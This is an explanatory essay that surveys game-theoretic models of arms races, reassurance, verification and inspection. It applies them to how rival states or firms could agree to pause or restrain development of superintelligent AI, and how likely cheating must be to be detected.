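In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fears like these can reinforce each other until they cause a war that neither side wants. He imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

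In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives each side a payoff of 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both attack together, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack and −0.5 for suffering one. This is a trust dilemma in which q* is one half. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking without good reason, through accident, irrationality or a secret taste for war, and both sides know these chances.

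If each side has a 20% chance of attacking even after choosing to hold back, that choice is worth 0.64 on average and choosing to attack is worth 0.4, so both choose to hold back. If one side's chance rises to 80%, the other does better to attack (0.1 against −0.14). The first side foresees this and attacks too, so war is certain. Fear doesn't build up gradually; the original risk is either too small to change anyone's choice or large enough to make both sides attack. For calm players who know the odds, the long chain of "he thinks that I think" therefore adds nothing.

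Fear does compound when it affects how likely a side is to make a mistake. Frightened people are quicker to shoot, which frightens the other side further. Schelling finds that something similar can happen between perfectly rational governments because of their warning systems. A government that fears attack more will act on weaker evidence. It then misses fewer real attacks but responds to more false alarms, which gives its rival reason to act on weaker evidence too. Governments watching for secret ASI projects could frighten each other in the same way if each started its own project on weaker and weaker evidence of the other's.

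Schelling compares rival states to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they cannot do business. A state can likewise gain by helping its rival watch it.

### How a few committed racers can unravel restraint

In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model how fear can build up gradually between fully rational players when each is unsure exactly what the other wants. Two states decide at the same moment whether to build a weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but only the range of its rival's possible costs. For ASI, c could stand for the danger that a government sees in building it.

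Suppose a state's cost of building, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, being the only builder brings an advantage of 5, and being the only one without the weapon brings a loss of 120. Then R = 0, T = 5 − c, P = −c and S = −120. A state whose cost is below 5 is a committed racer, which builds regardless of what its rival does. Only 5% of states are committed racers, and the other 95% are in a trust dilemma.

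If a state thinks its rival will build with probability p, it does better to build when its own cost is below 5(1 − p) + 120p. A 5% chance of meeting a committed racer therefore leads every state with a cost below about 11 to build. The chance of meeting a builder is then 11%, which leads every state with a cost below 17 to build. Repeating this reasoning raises the share that builds to 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally everyone. The race is certain, even though each state almost always faces a rival that prefers mutual restraint.

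Baliga and Sjöström prove that if a "multiplier condition" holds, this happens however small the advantage of building alone, and so however rare the committed racers. The condition is that, for every cost c, the share of states with costs up to c, multiplied by the loss from being the only one unarmed, is at least c. Intuitively, there must always be enough states that are slightly more reluctant than the ones already building. If the other 95% all had costs above 50, the unravelling would stop at once, because the 5% risk would lead only states with costs below 11 to build.

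This result is uncomfortable for ASI because estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to near-certain doom. But the model assumes that the two states' costs are independent, whereas much of the danger from ASI would be common to both. Baliga and Sjöström expect the result to hold when costs are partly shared, if enough private variation remains. The result also requires governments to reason through about nine steps of each other's reasoning, which real governments may not do. Baliga and Sjöström also find that the contagion cannot occur if one side's preferences are public knowledge, so a government that could prove how much it feared ASI might stop it alone.

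Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states might need little verification if each saw the other as rational, since neither would then have a reason to cheat. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model every state is rational and they all race, so each state would also need to know what the other wants.

### What talk can do

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can help even though every state wants its rival to disarm and will say whatever encourages that. They let each state send a free and unenforceable message, "Dove" or "Hawk", before it chooses. In the equilibrium they construct, the most reluctant states say Dove sincerely, while the states keenest to build say Dove and then build anyway. The states in between say Hawk, because they most want to avoid a mismatch, where one side builds and the other doesn't, and a Hawk message makes it clear what each side will do next. If both say Hawk, both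 hold back, and if only one does, both build. If both say Dove, the reluctant states trust each other, because the in-between states that kept the contagion going would have said Hawk.

As the temptation to build alone shrinks, the chance of a race in this equilibrium falls towards zero, but slowly. With the numbers used above, including 5% committed racers, both states hold back about 43% of the time. Both build about 30% of the time, and in the remaining 27% one state builds while the other trusts it. Both hold back about 63% of the time if only 1% are committed racers, and about 85% of the time if 0.1% are. Talk prevents many races but also leads to some betrayals, and the most dangerous states say the same things as the most peaceful ones. Baliga and Sjöström think Hitler was posing as peaceful in this way when he signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935.

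In other equilibria, both sides ignore the messages. Talk also doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, or when the problem is a faulty warning system.

### Building trust by taking risks

Actions can reveal more than words if a dishonest state would lose more by taking them than an honest one would. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

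*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) assigns numerical payoffs to Kydd's model. A benign state has R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. A hostile state has the same payoffs with R and T swapped, so it always prefers to cheat. Neither state knows which kind it faces. They play twice, and the stakes in the first round are a fraction α of those in the second.

Let t be the probability that the rival is benign, which Kydd calls trust. A benign state's critical belief is 50%, so if t is 20% and there is only one round, it races. With two rounds, benign states can show what they are by holding back in the first, provided that hostile states don't find it worthwhile to imitate them. The total payoffs over both rounds are:

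| | Holds back in round one | Cheats in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Benign state | α(3t − 1) + 2t | αt |
| Hostile state | α(2t − 1) + 2t | 2αt |

The benign state prefers to hold back if α is below 2t/(1 − 2t), and the hostile state prefers to cheat if α is above 2t. At 20% trust, the first round must therefore be worth between 40% and 67% of the second. If it were worth less, hostile states would give up so little by holding back that they would do so too. If it were worth more, holding back would be too risky for benign states.

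Kydd emphasises that such a range exists however low trust is, but it becomes very narrow as trust falls. At 10% trust it runs from 20% to 25%, and at 5% from 10% to about 11%. Governments that barely trust each other would have to judge the size of their gestures more precisely than they probably can. Yoder and Haynes also found that people who played the game in a laboratory cooperated less often than the model predicts.

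In a race to ASI, a state might try to reassure a rival by shutting down a large training project. This would prove little if a hostile state could do the same and carry on in a hidden data centre, because it would give up almost nothing. The shutdown is better evidence of a state's intentions when its rival is more likely to find a hidden project.

One firm may also have to stop before the other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race between two firms, in which a rational rival stops once it learns that the other firm has stopped, and a "crazy" one never stops. The firm that stops first risks that its rival is crazy, or that a rational rival will be slow to learn that it has stopped. Stopping first therefore takes more trust than stopping together, so at intermediate levels of trust two firms could stop at an agreed moment, although neither would stop first.

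Acemoglu and Wolitzky reach a more favourable result for going first, because in their model the second state sees the first one's move before choosing. Let R = 1, T = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −1. If the states choose simultaneously, each can tolerate up to a 33% chance that its rival is hostile. If one chooses first and the other always sees its choice correctly, the first can tolerate up to 50%, because it can no longer gain by surprising its rival. This limit falls to 44% if the second state mistakes restraint for racing 10% of the time, and to 17% if it does so 40% of the time.

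### Mistakes that detection cannot correct

A government may race by mistake because it wrongly thinks its rival is cheating, overestimates the prize, or underestimates the danger. Detection corrects only the first error, which concerns q. The other two concern T.

Suppose a government has the same payoffs for winning and catastrophe as before, but puts the chance of losing control at 5% when it is really 20%. It thinks that T is 0.5, when T is really −1, and so believes it would gain by cheating on a restrained rival. Full access to the rival's data centres would only confirm that the rival was restrained, so the government might still cheat. It needs better evidence about whether anyone can control ASI, and it is in the rival's interest to share that evidence.

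Accurate information about a rival's conduct may not be enough to prevent conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish mistrust, which is doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which is an error about what it did, and misunderstanding, which is doubt about what it has seen or believes. In their repeated model, two benign states eventually learn to trust each other if both know whenever one has misread the other's move. If these errors are private, a single one can lead to permanent conflict, because the state that was misread doesn't know what its rival is reacting to. The model makes the extreme assumption that each state cares only about the present round, but its results suggest that governments gain from sharing their monitoring results as well as from having them.

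The doubt behind a state's apparent incentive to cheat can be justified. The 20% in Katzke and Futerman's example might be accurate, or too low. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Kydd's conclusion that tragic spirals between states that want only security are probably "a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. On that view, most states that end up in a conflict have a real enemy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that when interactions repeat, tragic conflicts can be common even if misperceptions are very rare.

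Scholars known as offensive realists go further and hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst, which here means acting as though q were 0. That is sensible only when q* is close to 1, as it would be for a state that expected a rival's ASI to be ruinous and its own to be fairly safe, whereas a state with a q* of 44% would be turning down a good bet.

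Anyone who calls a government's fear of its rival illusory has to show that the government would prefer restraint if it were sure of the rival, and that the rival is holding back or would do so if reassured. Katzke and Futerman derive both from the assumption that every state puts survival first. A government that doubts its rival puts survival first needs evidence from the rival's behaviour, but a rival hiding a project will try to make its behaviour look like a compliant state's.

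## Models of detection: how likely and how soon cheating must be found

A clean inspection report is evidence of restraint only to the extent that the inspection would have caught a cheater. The usual measure is the detection probability, d, the chance that others discover a cheater while they still have time to respond. How high d must be depends on whether the aim is to reassure a state that fears others are cheating or to deter a state that is tempted to cheat.

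### What a clean report is worth

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, and would hold back if that figure fell below 10%. Suppose it had a monitoring system that would catch 60% of secret projects and never raise a false alarm, and the system found nothing. In 100 situations like this, China would have a secret project in 20, and the system would miss 8 of them. The United States would get a clean report in those 8 situations and in the 80 with no project, so China would be cheating in 8 of 88 cases, or about 9%. That is just below the 10% threshold, so the United States does better to hold back, even though its system misses 40% of secret projects.

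The general rule uses the odds of cheating, which are the chance of cheating divided by the chance of compliance. If the system has no false alarms, a clean report multiplies these odds by 1 − d, so in the example they fall from 0.25 to 0.1. The table shows the smallest d at which one clean report lowers a state's suspicion to a level it can tolerate, for different starting suspicions and tolerances.

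| Suspicion before the report | Can tolerate 10% | Can tolerate 20% | Can tolerate 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | none needed | none needed |
| 50% | 89% | 75% | none needed |
| 80% | 97% | 94% | 69% |

Tolerating 10% doubt is the same as having a critical belief of 90%. The other two columns correspond to critical beliefs of 80% and 44%. A government that puts its own risk of losing control at 20% has a critical belief of 80% if it thinks life under a rival's ASI would be as bad as extinction, and 44% if it thinks that life would be merely bad. Verification can be "far from perfect" for a mildly suspicious state, as Katzke and Futerman hope, but it must be nearly perfect for a state that already thinks its rival is probably cheating and is terrified of the result.

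Katzke and Futerman expect trust to build as states watch each other keep a treaty. A second clean report from an independent check that also catches 60% of projects would lower the suspicion from 9% to about 4%, and a third would lower it to under 2%. But a project hidden well enough to pass one check will probably pass the next, so repeated reports from the same satellites and inspectors would lower the suspicion by less. A clean report covers only what China has done so far. The 20% is a guess about what China will do, and a report can settle that only if the United States would notice a later project in time.

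### False alarms

Now suppose the same system wrongly accuses a compliant state 10% of the time. In 100 situations, it would catch 12 of the 20 projects and miss 8. It would also raise 8 false alarms in the 80 compliant cases and give clean reports in the other 72. China would be cheating after 8 of the 80 clean reports, or 10%, so a clean report now only brings the United States to its break-even point. An alarm would be right 12 times in 20, or 60% of the time. Since that is far above the 10% the United States can tolerate, it would build after any alarm. In two of every five such cases, it would be racing against a country that had complied.

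Describing a detector requires its chance of accusing an innocent state as well as its chance of catching a violation. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, said in 1979 that American intelligence agencies rated verification by the chance of detection, with "high confidence" meaning 90% to 100%. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) objects that a government could score 100% by treating every scrap of evidence as a violation. He instead describes a detector by a curve, where each point pairs a chance of catching a cheater with the corresponding chance of accusing an innocent state. A government that demands stronger evidence before accusing moves down the curve, so it catches fewer cheaters and accuses fewer innocent states.

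Two officials can also reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarm. The alarm in the example is six times as likely if China is cheating as if it is not (60% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of cheating by six. An official who put the probability of cheating at 2% before the alarm would raise it to about 11%, and one who started at 70% would raise it to about 93%.

### How much detection deters

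Reassurance does not stop a state for which T is greater than R. Such a state compares the certain R it gets from complying with a gamble. If it cheats, it gets P when others discover the project in time and resume racing, and T when they don't, so cheating is worth dP + (1 − d)T on average. It complies if R is at least that much, which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what successful cheating adds to the payoff from restraint, and the denominator is what a cheater loses if others catch it. Here is the threshold for several of the prisoner's dilemmas already described, and for the one in Gan's model of a pause:

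| Game | T | R | P | d needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked payoffs | 4 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, with a more dangerous race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Abraham and colleagues, with c = 1 | 7.4 | 6 | 5 | 58% |
| Two equal racers, 5% risk of catastrophe | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Gan | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 32% |

A system that missed four in ten secret projects would deter cheating in all of these games. The detection rate needed for deterrence falls as P falls, because getting caught then leads to a more dangerous race. It rises towards 100% if mutual restraint is barely better than mutual racing, because a cheater then loses little by being caught.

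False alarms weaken deterrence as well as reassurance. If a compliant state sets off a false alarm with probability f, and both states then race, complying is worth less and the detection threshold rises from d* to d* + f(1 − d*). Gan's 32% threshold would rise to about 39% if f were 10%, and to 52% if f were 30%. False alarms also harm the inspected state, and *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty's 1996 book on verification, notes that both sides want to avoid them.

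Because no inspector knows the other side's T, a treaty designer who thought 32% was enough would be wise to aim well above it. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) deals with noisy evidence about a state whose payoffs are uncertain, and mentions an earlier method that tried to maximise "excess deterrence".

### Inspection games

So far d has been a fixed property of the detector, but inspectors have limited time and money and must choose when to look. Inspection games model that choice. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces them to 1960s arms control research, and game theorists have since applied them to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

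In 1962, the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied a problem in which an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover, and the other side can break the rules at most once. With one visit and two periods, an inspector who always visited in the same period would leave the other unguarded. Suppose the inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 1 if a violation escapes, and gets 0 if there is none. The best plan is then to visit in the first period one time in three and otherwise save the visit for the second. An unused visit is valuable because it deters a violation in the second period, which would otherwise go undetected.

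The simplest version has one period. The inspector decides whether to pay for an inspection and the other side decides whether to cheat, each without seeing the other's choice. If the inspector always inspected, the other side would comply and the inspections would be wasted, but if the inspector then stopped, the other side would cheat. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

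Suppose the tempted state has the ranked payoffs T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2. An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and catches 60% of violations, and catching one raises that payoff by 10. The table shows the equilibrium and the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Case | How often the inspector inspects | How often the other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 83% | 17% |
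| An inspection catches 90% of violations | 56% | 11% |
| An inspection costs half as much | 83% | 8% |
| Being caught is worse (P = 1) | 56% | 17% |

A harsher punishment only lets the inspector inspect less often and does not reduce cheating at all. A better detector reduces cheating somewhat, but its main effect is also fewer inspections. If the chance that an inspection catches a cheater rises from 60% to 90%, the inspection rate falls from 83% to 56%. A cheater's overall chance of being caught stays at 50%, just enough to leave it indifferent between cheating and complying. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) lists among several paradoxes of information that governments use verification technology less often as it improves.

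Governments don't decide by coin toss, but complacency can produce a similar result. After years of clean reports, a legislature may see no reason to keep paying for inspectors. In the models, the inspector can address this by committing to a schedule in advance. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) finds that if an inspector commits to the same random schedule it would have used anyway, the other side complies for as long as inspections remain, instead of cheating some of the time. In the example, an announced and binding inspection rate slightly above 83% would make compliance the better choice every time. This is a reason to write the number of inspections and their funding into the treaty.

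Better detection can also have odd effects on what an alarm means. O'Neill models an inspector who does not know how tempted the other side is, and compares two detectors:

| | Original detector | Improved detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the other side cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of an alarm if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| How often it cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 63% | 50% |
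| Chance of cheating when there is no alarm | 50% | 3% |

The improved detector is better in every technical respect and cuts cheating by more than three quarters. Its alarms are less conclusive, however, because although the evidence is more reliable, the inspector has more reason to doubt that anyone would dare to cheat. O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to give unambiguous evidence. He thought they should have cared about how well it deterred cheating.

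In another of his examples, a better detector raises cheating slightly, from 12.5% to 14.3%. It is especially good at avoiding false accusations, so the inspector demands stronger evidence before accusing anyone. Both sides still prefer the better detector. Better inspection usually lowers cheating in these models, but by less than the technical improvement alone would suggest, because the people using it change their behaviour.

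### An agreement with a clock

Detecting a violation too late does not deter cheating. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) therefore adds a "critical time" to inspection games, the longest inspectors can take to find a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. For ASI, the critical time is the response window, and in *Agreements Have a Clock* Gan tries to work out how long that window would be and how it would change.

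Gan has in mind agreements such as "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause for five years once AI matched top human experts. In Gan's main example, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI systems for 36 months but continue safety research. The agreement therefore delays ASI without banning it.

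The payoffs come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. In the usual letters (Gan writes C for R, and R for P):

R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2

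P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the detection threshold is 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

Gan then links d to time. Evidence of a secret project turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the window is 12 months, a 32% chance needs about 0.032 findings a month, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a project. Even this rate makes cheating a bad enough bet to deter it. An attempt made anyway would succeed about two times in three, and reducing that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

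Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, where m is the rate of findings per month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing (R − P), so neither country will pay for more than about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the chance of a finding reaches the 32% needed to deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

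The window gets shorter because computing power keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that cheats at month 24 starts from the same AI systems as one that cheats at month 0, but has far more chips to improve them with. Copying from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but there is less to copy as the gap closes, so a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The table shows how this changes during the pause. An agreement is worth signing only if its payoff after monitoring costs is at least 1.0, the payoff from racing.

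| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff drops to 1.0 at month 18.9, and from then on the two countries would rather race than pay. Nothing visible has changed, since the leader has the same lead as on the first day. A fixed standard for detection also stops working. A rule that inspectors must find any secret project within a year would be just adequate at the start, but a follower that cheated in month 12 would overtake the leader less than nine months later.

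This table gives the last month in which the agreement can hold. That date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long the other side takes to restart its own programme after cheating is found.

| Cost of monitoring | Restarts at once | Takes one month | Takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

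The model applies only up to month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart is so near that a cheating follower could not catch up before it. If the cost doubled, the countries would not sign at all. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the main example's date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The countries can also make the agreement last longer by committing to the same safety research and verifying it. This makes cooperation safer and so worth more, which moves the date to month 25.5.

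### Rivals that are nearly equal

Two countries with similar programmes have less time to detect each other's cheating. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

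If the two countries have equally capable AI, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. How long an agreement can last then depends on T, the number of months of full-speed progress that makes a lead decisive. If T is six months, no agreement can start at the main example's monitoring cost. If T is 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8. Doubts about whether a small lead in AI would win a war seem to be about the size of T, so they also bear on how much time inspectors have.

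A gap between the countries can also be destabilising. If the leader would get 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, and the date falls to month 10.8.

### How far to trust the dates

All of Gan's inputs are illustrative, as the paper says. No evidence supports valuing control at four times survival, and nobody knows what monitoring would cost in these units. The claim that there is a deadline is more believable than any particular date for it, because it assumes only that a hidden project would run faster on more chips. A treaty that also froze the stock of chips would delay the deadline, though.

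Gan also leaves out false findings, and counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspection might expose. Another assumption, that a breakout is decisive, favours cheating. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then.

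Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on one of these inputs, the chance of catastrophe for a lone cheater, which Gan puts at 20%. If it were above 34%, T would be below R and the incentive to cheat would be only apparent. The countries would then not need deterrence, but each would still need reassurance that the other was complying. At 35%, for example, T is 2.45 and S is 0.45, and each country would need to be about 92% sure of the other's compliance to comply itself.

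### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that his colleagues spent too much effort on detection and too little on what would follow it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He posed the problem as a question in the title of his better-known article of January 1961, "After Detection, What?" In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Roberts (2001) quotes his warning that a state will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

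In the deterrence formula, a discovered cheater always ends up with P. If the cheater instead thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will respond to a discovery, d has to be 64% for the combined probability of discovery and response to reach Gan's 32% threshold. If the cheater thinks the chance of a response is below 32%, even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating.

The required chance of detection also depends on how others respond to cheating. Iklé distinguished measures that merely restore the military position from measures that punish the violator. He summed up a cheater's view of restoration as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If a caught cheater is no worse off than if it had complied, its payoff is R instead of P, and the formula requires d to be 100%. With the ranked payoffs, a 50% chance of detection is enough if the response pushes the cheater down to 2, and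 33% is enough if it pushes the cheater down to 1.

Iklé doubted that governments would punish violations reliably. He thought that the world soon forgets violations, and that the injured government may not want to endanger its other policies. Punishment also demands a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, which must spend more on defence and accept a greater risk of military competition. Forty years later, Roberts noted that specialised treaty bodies dealt with violations and that the UN Security Council had a part in enforcement, both of which Iklé had hardly anticipated. But Roberts also found that states tended to show little interest in violations that did not threaten them.

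With ASI, the injured state would risk more than money and tension. Its obvious reply to a secret project is to resume its own, which may bring about the catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent. A threat to do so is credible only if the injured state would rather race than wait, meaning that P is greater than S. This holds in Gan's main example, where P is 1.0 and S is 0.6. But the scenario from which Gan takes the speed of AI progress is far more dangerous than those payoffs imply. In it, an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared to 2.3% for a 36-month pause. At those odds, a leader that caught the follower cheating would do better to keep waiting. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating.

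Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes credible. At the main example's monitoring cost, the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the countries would have to keep the pause without a credible threat.

Katzke and Futerman think enforcement would probably be unnecessary. If racing is as dangerous as they argue, no state would want ASI once it had even limited trust that others were not building it, and fear of conflict might be "enforcement enough". They and Gan agree that the danger makes restraint attractive, but disagree about how it affects a cheater. For Katzke and Futerman, the danger applies to anyone who builds ASI, so it lowers T below R and no state needs to be deterred. In Gan's dangerous scenario, it mainly lowers the payoff from responding to a cheater, because two programmes are much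 riskier than one.

Which view is right depends on the chance that a lone cheater causes a catastrophe. With Gan's national values, a 2.3% risk during the pause and an 80% risk in a race, T exceeds R only if the lone cheater's risk is below about 29%. If it were 40%, half the risk in a race, as in Gan's main example, T would be 2.2 and R about 2.7, and Katzke and Futerman would be right. If it were 15%, T would be 3.45, and a country could cheat knowing that its rival was too frightened to respond. A government is therefore hardest to hold to an agreement if it believes that it can build ASI safely on its own but that a race would be deadly.

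### What rivals must be able to see

Both sides of this argument consider a single breach, but real rivals watch each other for years and can adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate. A firm that goes beyond the threshold earns more at its rival's expense, but exposes both firms to a disaster that would end all their profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

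If each firm can see the other's progress at once, a cheater gains no head start because its rival starts racing immediately. The payoff from cheating, T, then falls to the payoff from mutual racing, P, and permanent pacing can last whenever both firms prefer it to permanent racing. Each firm is held to pacing by the other's threat to race forever after any breach. This requires the danger to be moderate enough that racing is the best reply to a racer, a condition that fails in Gan's dangerous scenario. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, pacing can survive above that level of danger, because each firm would rather stay at the threshold whatever the other does.

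They then suppose that a firm sees its rival's systems only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead during the lag, and keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the danger. The figures below come from applying their formula to one set of values, with a constant risk whenever a firm is past the threshold. One period is the time a firm at full speed would take to multiply its profits about sevenfold if its rival stood still.

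| Chance of disaster in one period of racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 39% | none |
| 45% | 0.09 periods |
| 55% | 0.35 periods |
| 59% | 0.61 periods |
| 63% or more | any lag |

Below 39%, the firms race even if they can see everything, because racing is worth more to them. Transparency therefore matters only in the middle range, and most near the bottom, where a short delay is enough to make the firms race. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the non-profit METR.

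These models assume that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its maker deploys it. That is reasonable for a commercial product, but much less so for ASI. A state could use a secret ASI against its rivals before they knew it existed, and an uncontrolled system could cause a disaster inside the laboratory that built it. Rivals who could see only deployed systems might then learn of the breach too late to respond.

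## Models in which detection does harm: secrets, known leads and preventive attack

The models of detection described so far include two drawbacks of monitoring, its expense and its false alarms. Otherwise, they assume that a clearer view of the rival benefits every complying state. But monitoring can also expose secrets unrelated to an agreement, show rivals how close they are to each other in the race, or help a frightened government choose when and where to attack.

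### Inspections that expose too much

An arms race costs both sides money and often leaves neither ahead, so rivals should be able to agree on something cheaper. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they seldom do because inspection open enough to prove compliance may also weaken the inspected state by revealing its secrets. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. Fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain why agreements are rare, they argue, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

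In their model, state B can try to arm, and state A can respond with war or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to admit inspectors. Inspectors make A more likely to catch an attempt to arm, but they may also improve A's prospects in a war, for example by finding targets. An agreement therefore holds only if A sees enough to deter B from arming, but does not learn so much that it would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Inspection can give A a real incentive to break the agreement even if A never doubted that B was complying.

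The table applies these two conditions to invented values. Without an agreement, the two states would fight. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.5 and succeeds 10% of the time. A sees nothing without inspectors, and access improves A's prospects in a war by as much as it worsens B's. Both states value the future almost as much as the present. The last two columns give the chance that A catches any one attempt.

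| What the agreement saves the two states | What new weapons add to B's prospects in a war | What full access adds to A's prospects | Least monitoring that deters B | Most monitoring that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 19% | 75% |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 30% | 19% |
| 10 | 60 | 10 | 56% | 45% |
| 20 | 60 | 10 | 21% | 100% |

In the second and third cases, deterring B takes more monitoring than B can safely allow, so no agreement is possible. A more tempting weapon makes an agreement harder to reach, because B needs closer monitoring and has more to gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. A more destructive conflict makes one easier to reach, because both states lose more if the agreement ends.

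If access gave A no military advantage, some agreement would always be possible in this model, no matter how tempting the weapon or how slow A's response. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. In Gan's model of an AI pause, agreement may still be impossible because the countries may be unwilling to pay for enough monitoring. Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of inspectors as negligible compared to that of an arms race or a war, which is probably right for missiles.

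Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection would have shown how to reach him. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. That seems too confident, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely, and the United States would have had to accept that.

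The trade-off also explains which weapons governments agreed to limit between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow the construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused, partly because they would have discovered how few supplies it had. Britain worried about the reaction of France as well as of its enemies, because France relied on a British guarantee against German attack.

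In the Cold War, the superpowers tried twice to agree on removing land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they could not accept them at home. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors limited access, including a sensor at a factory exit that showed whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

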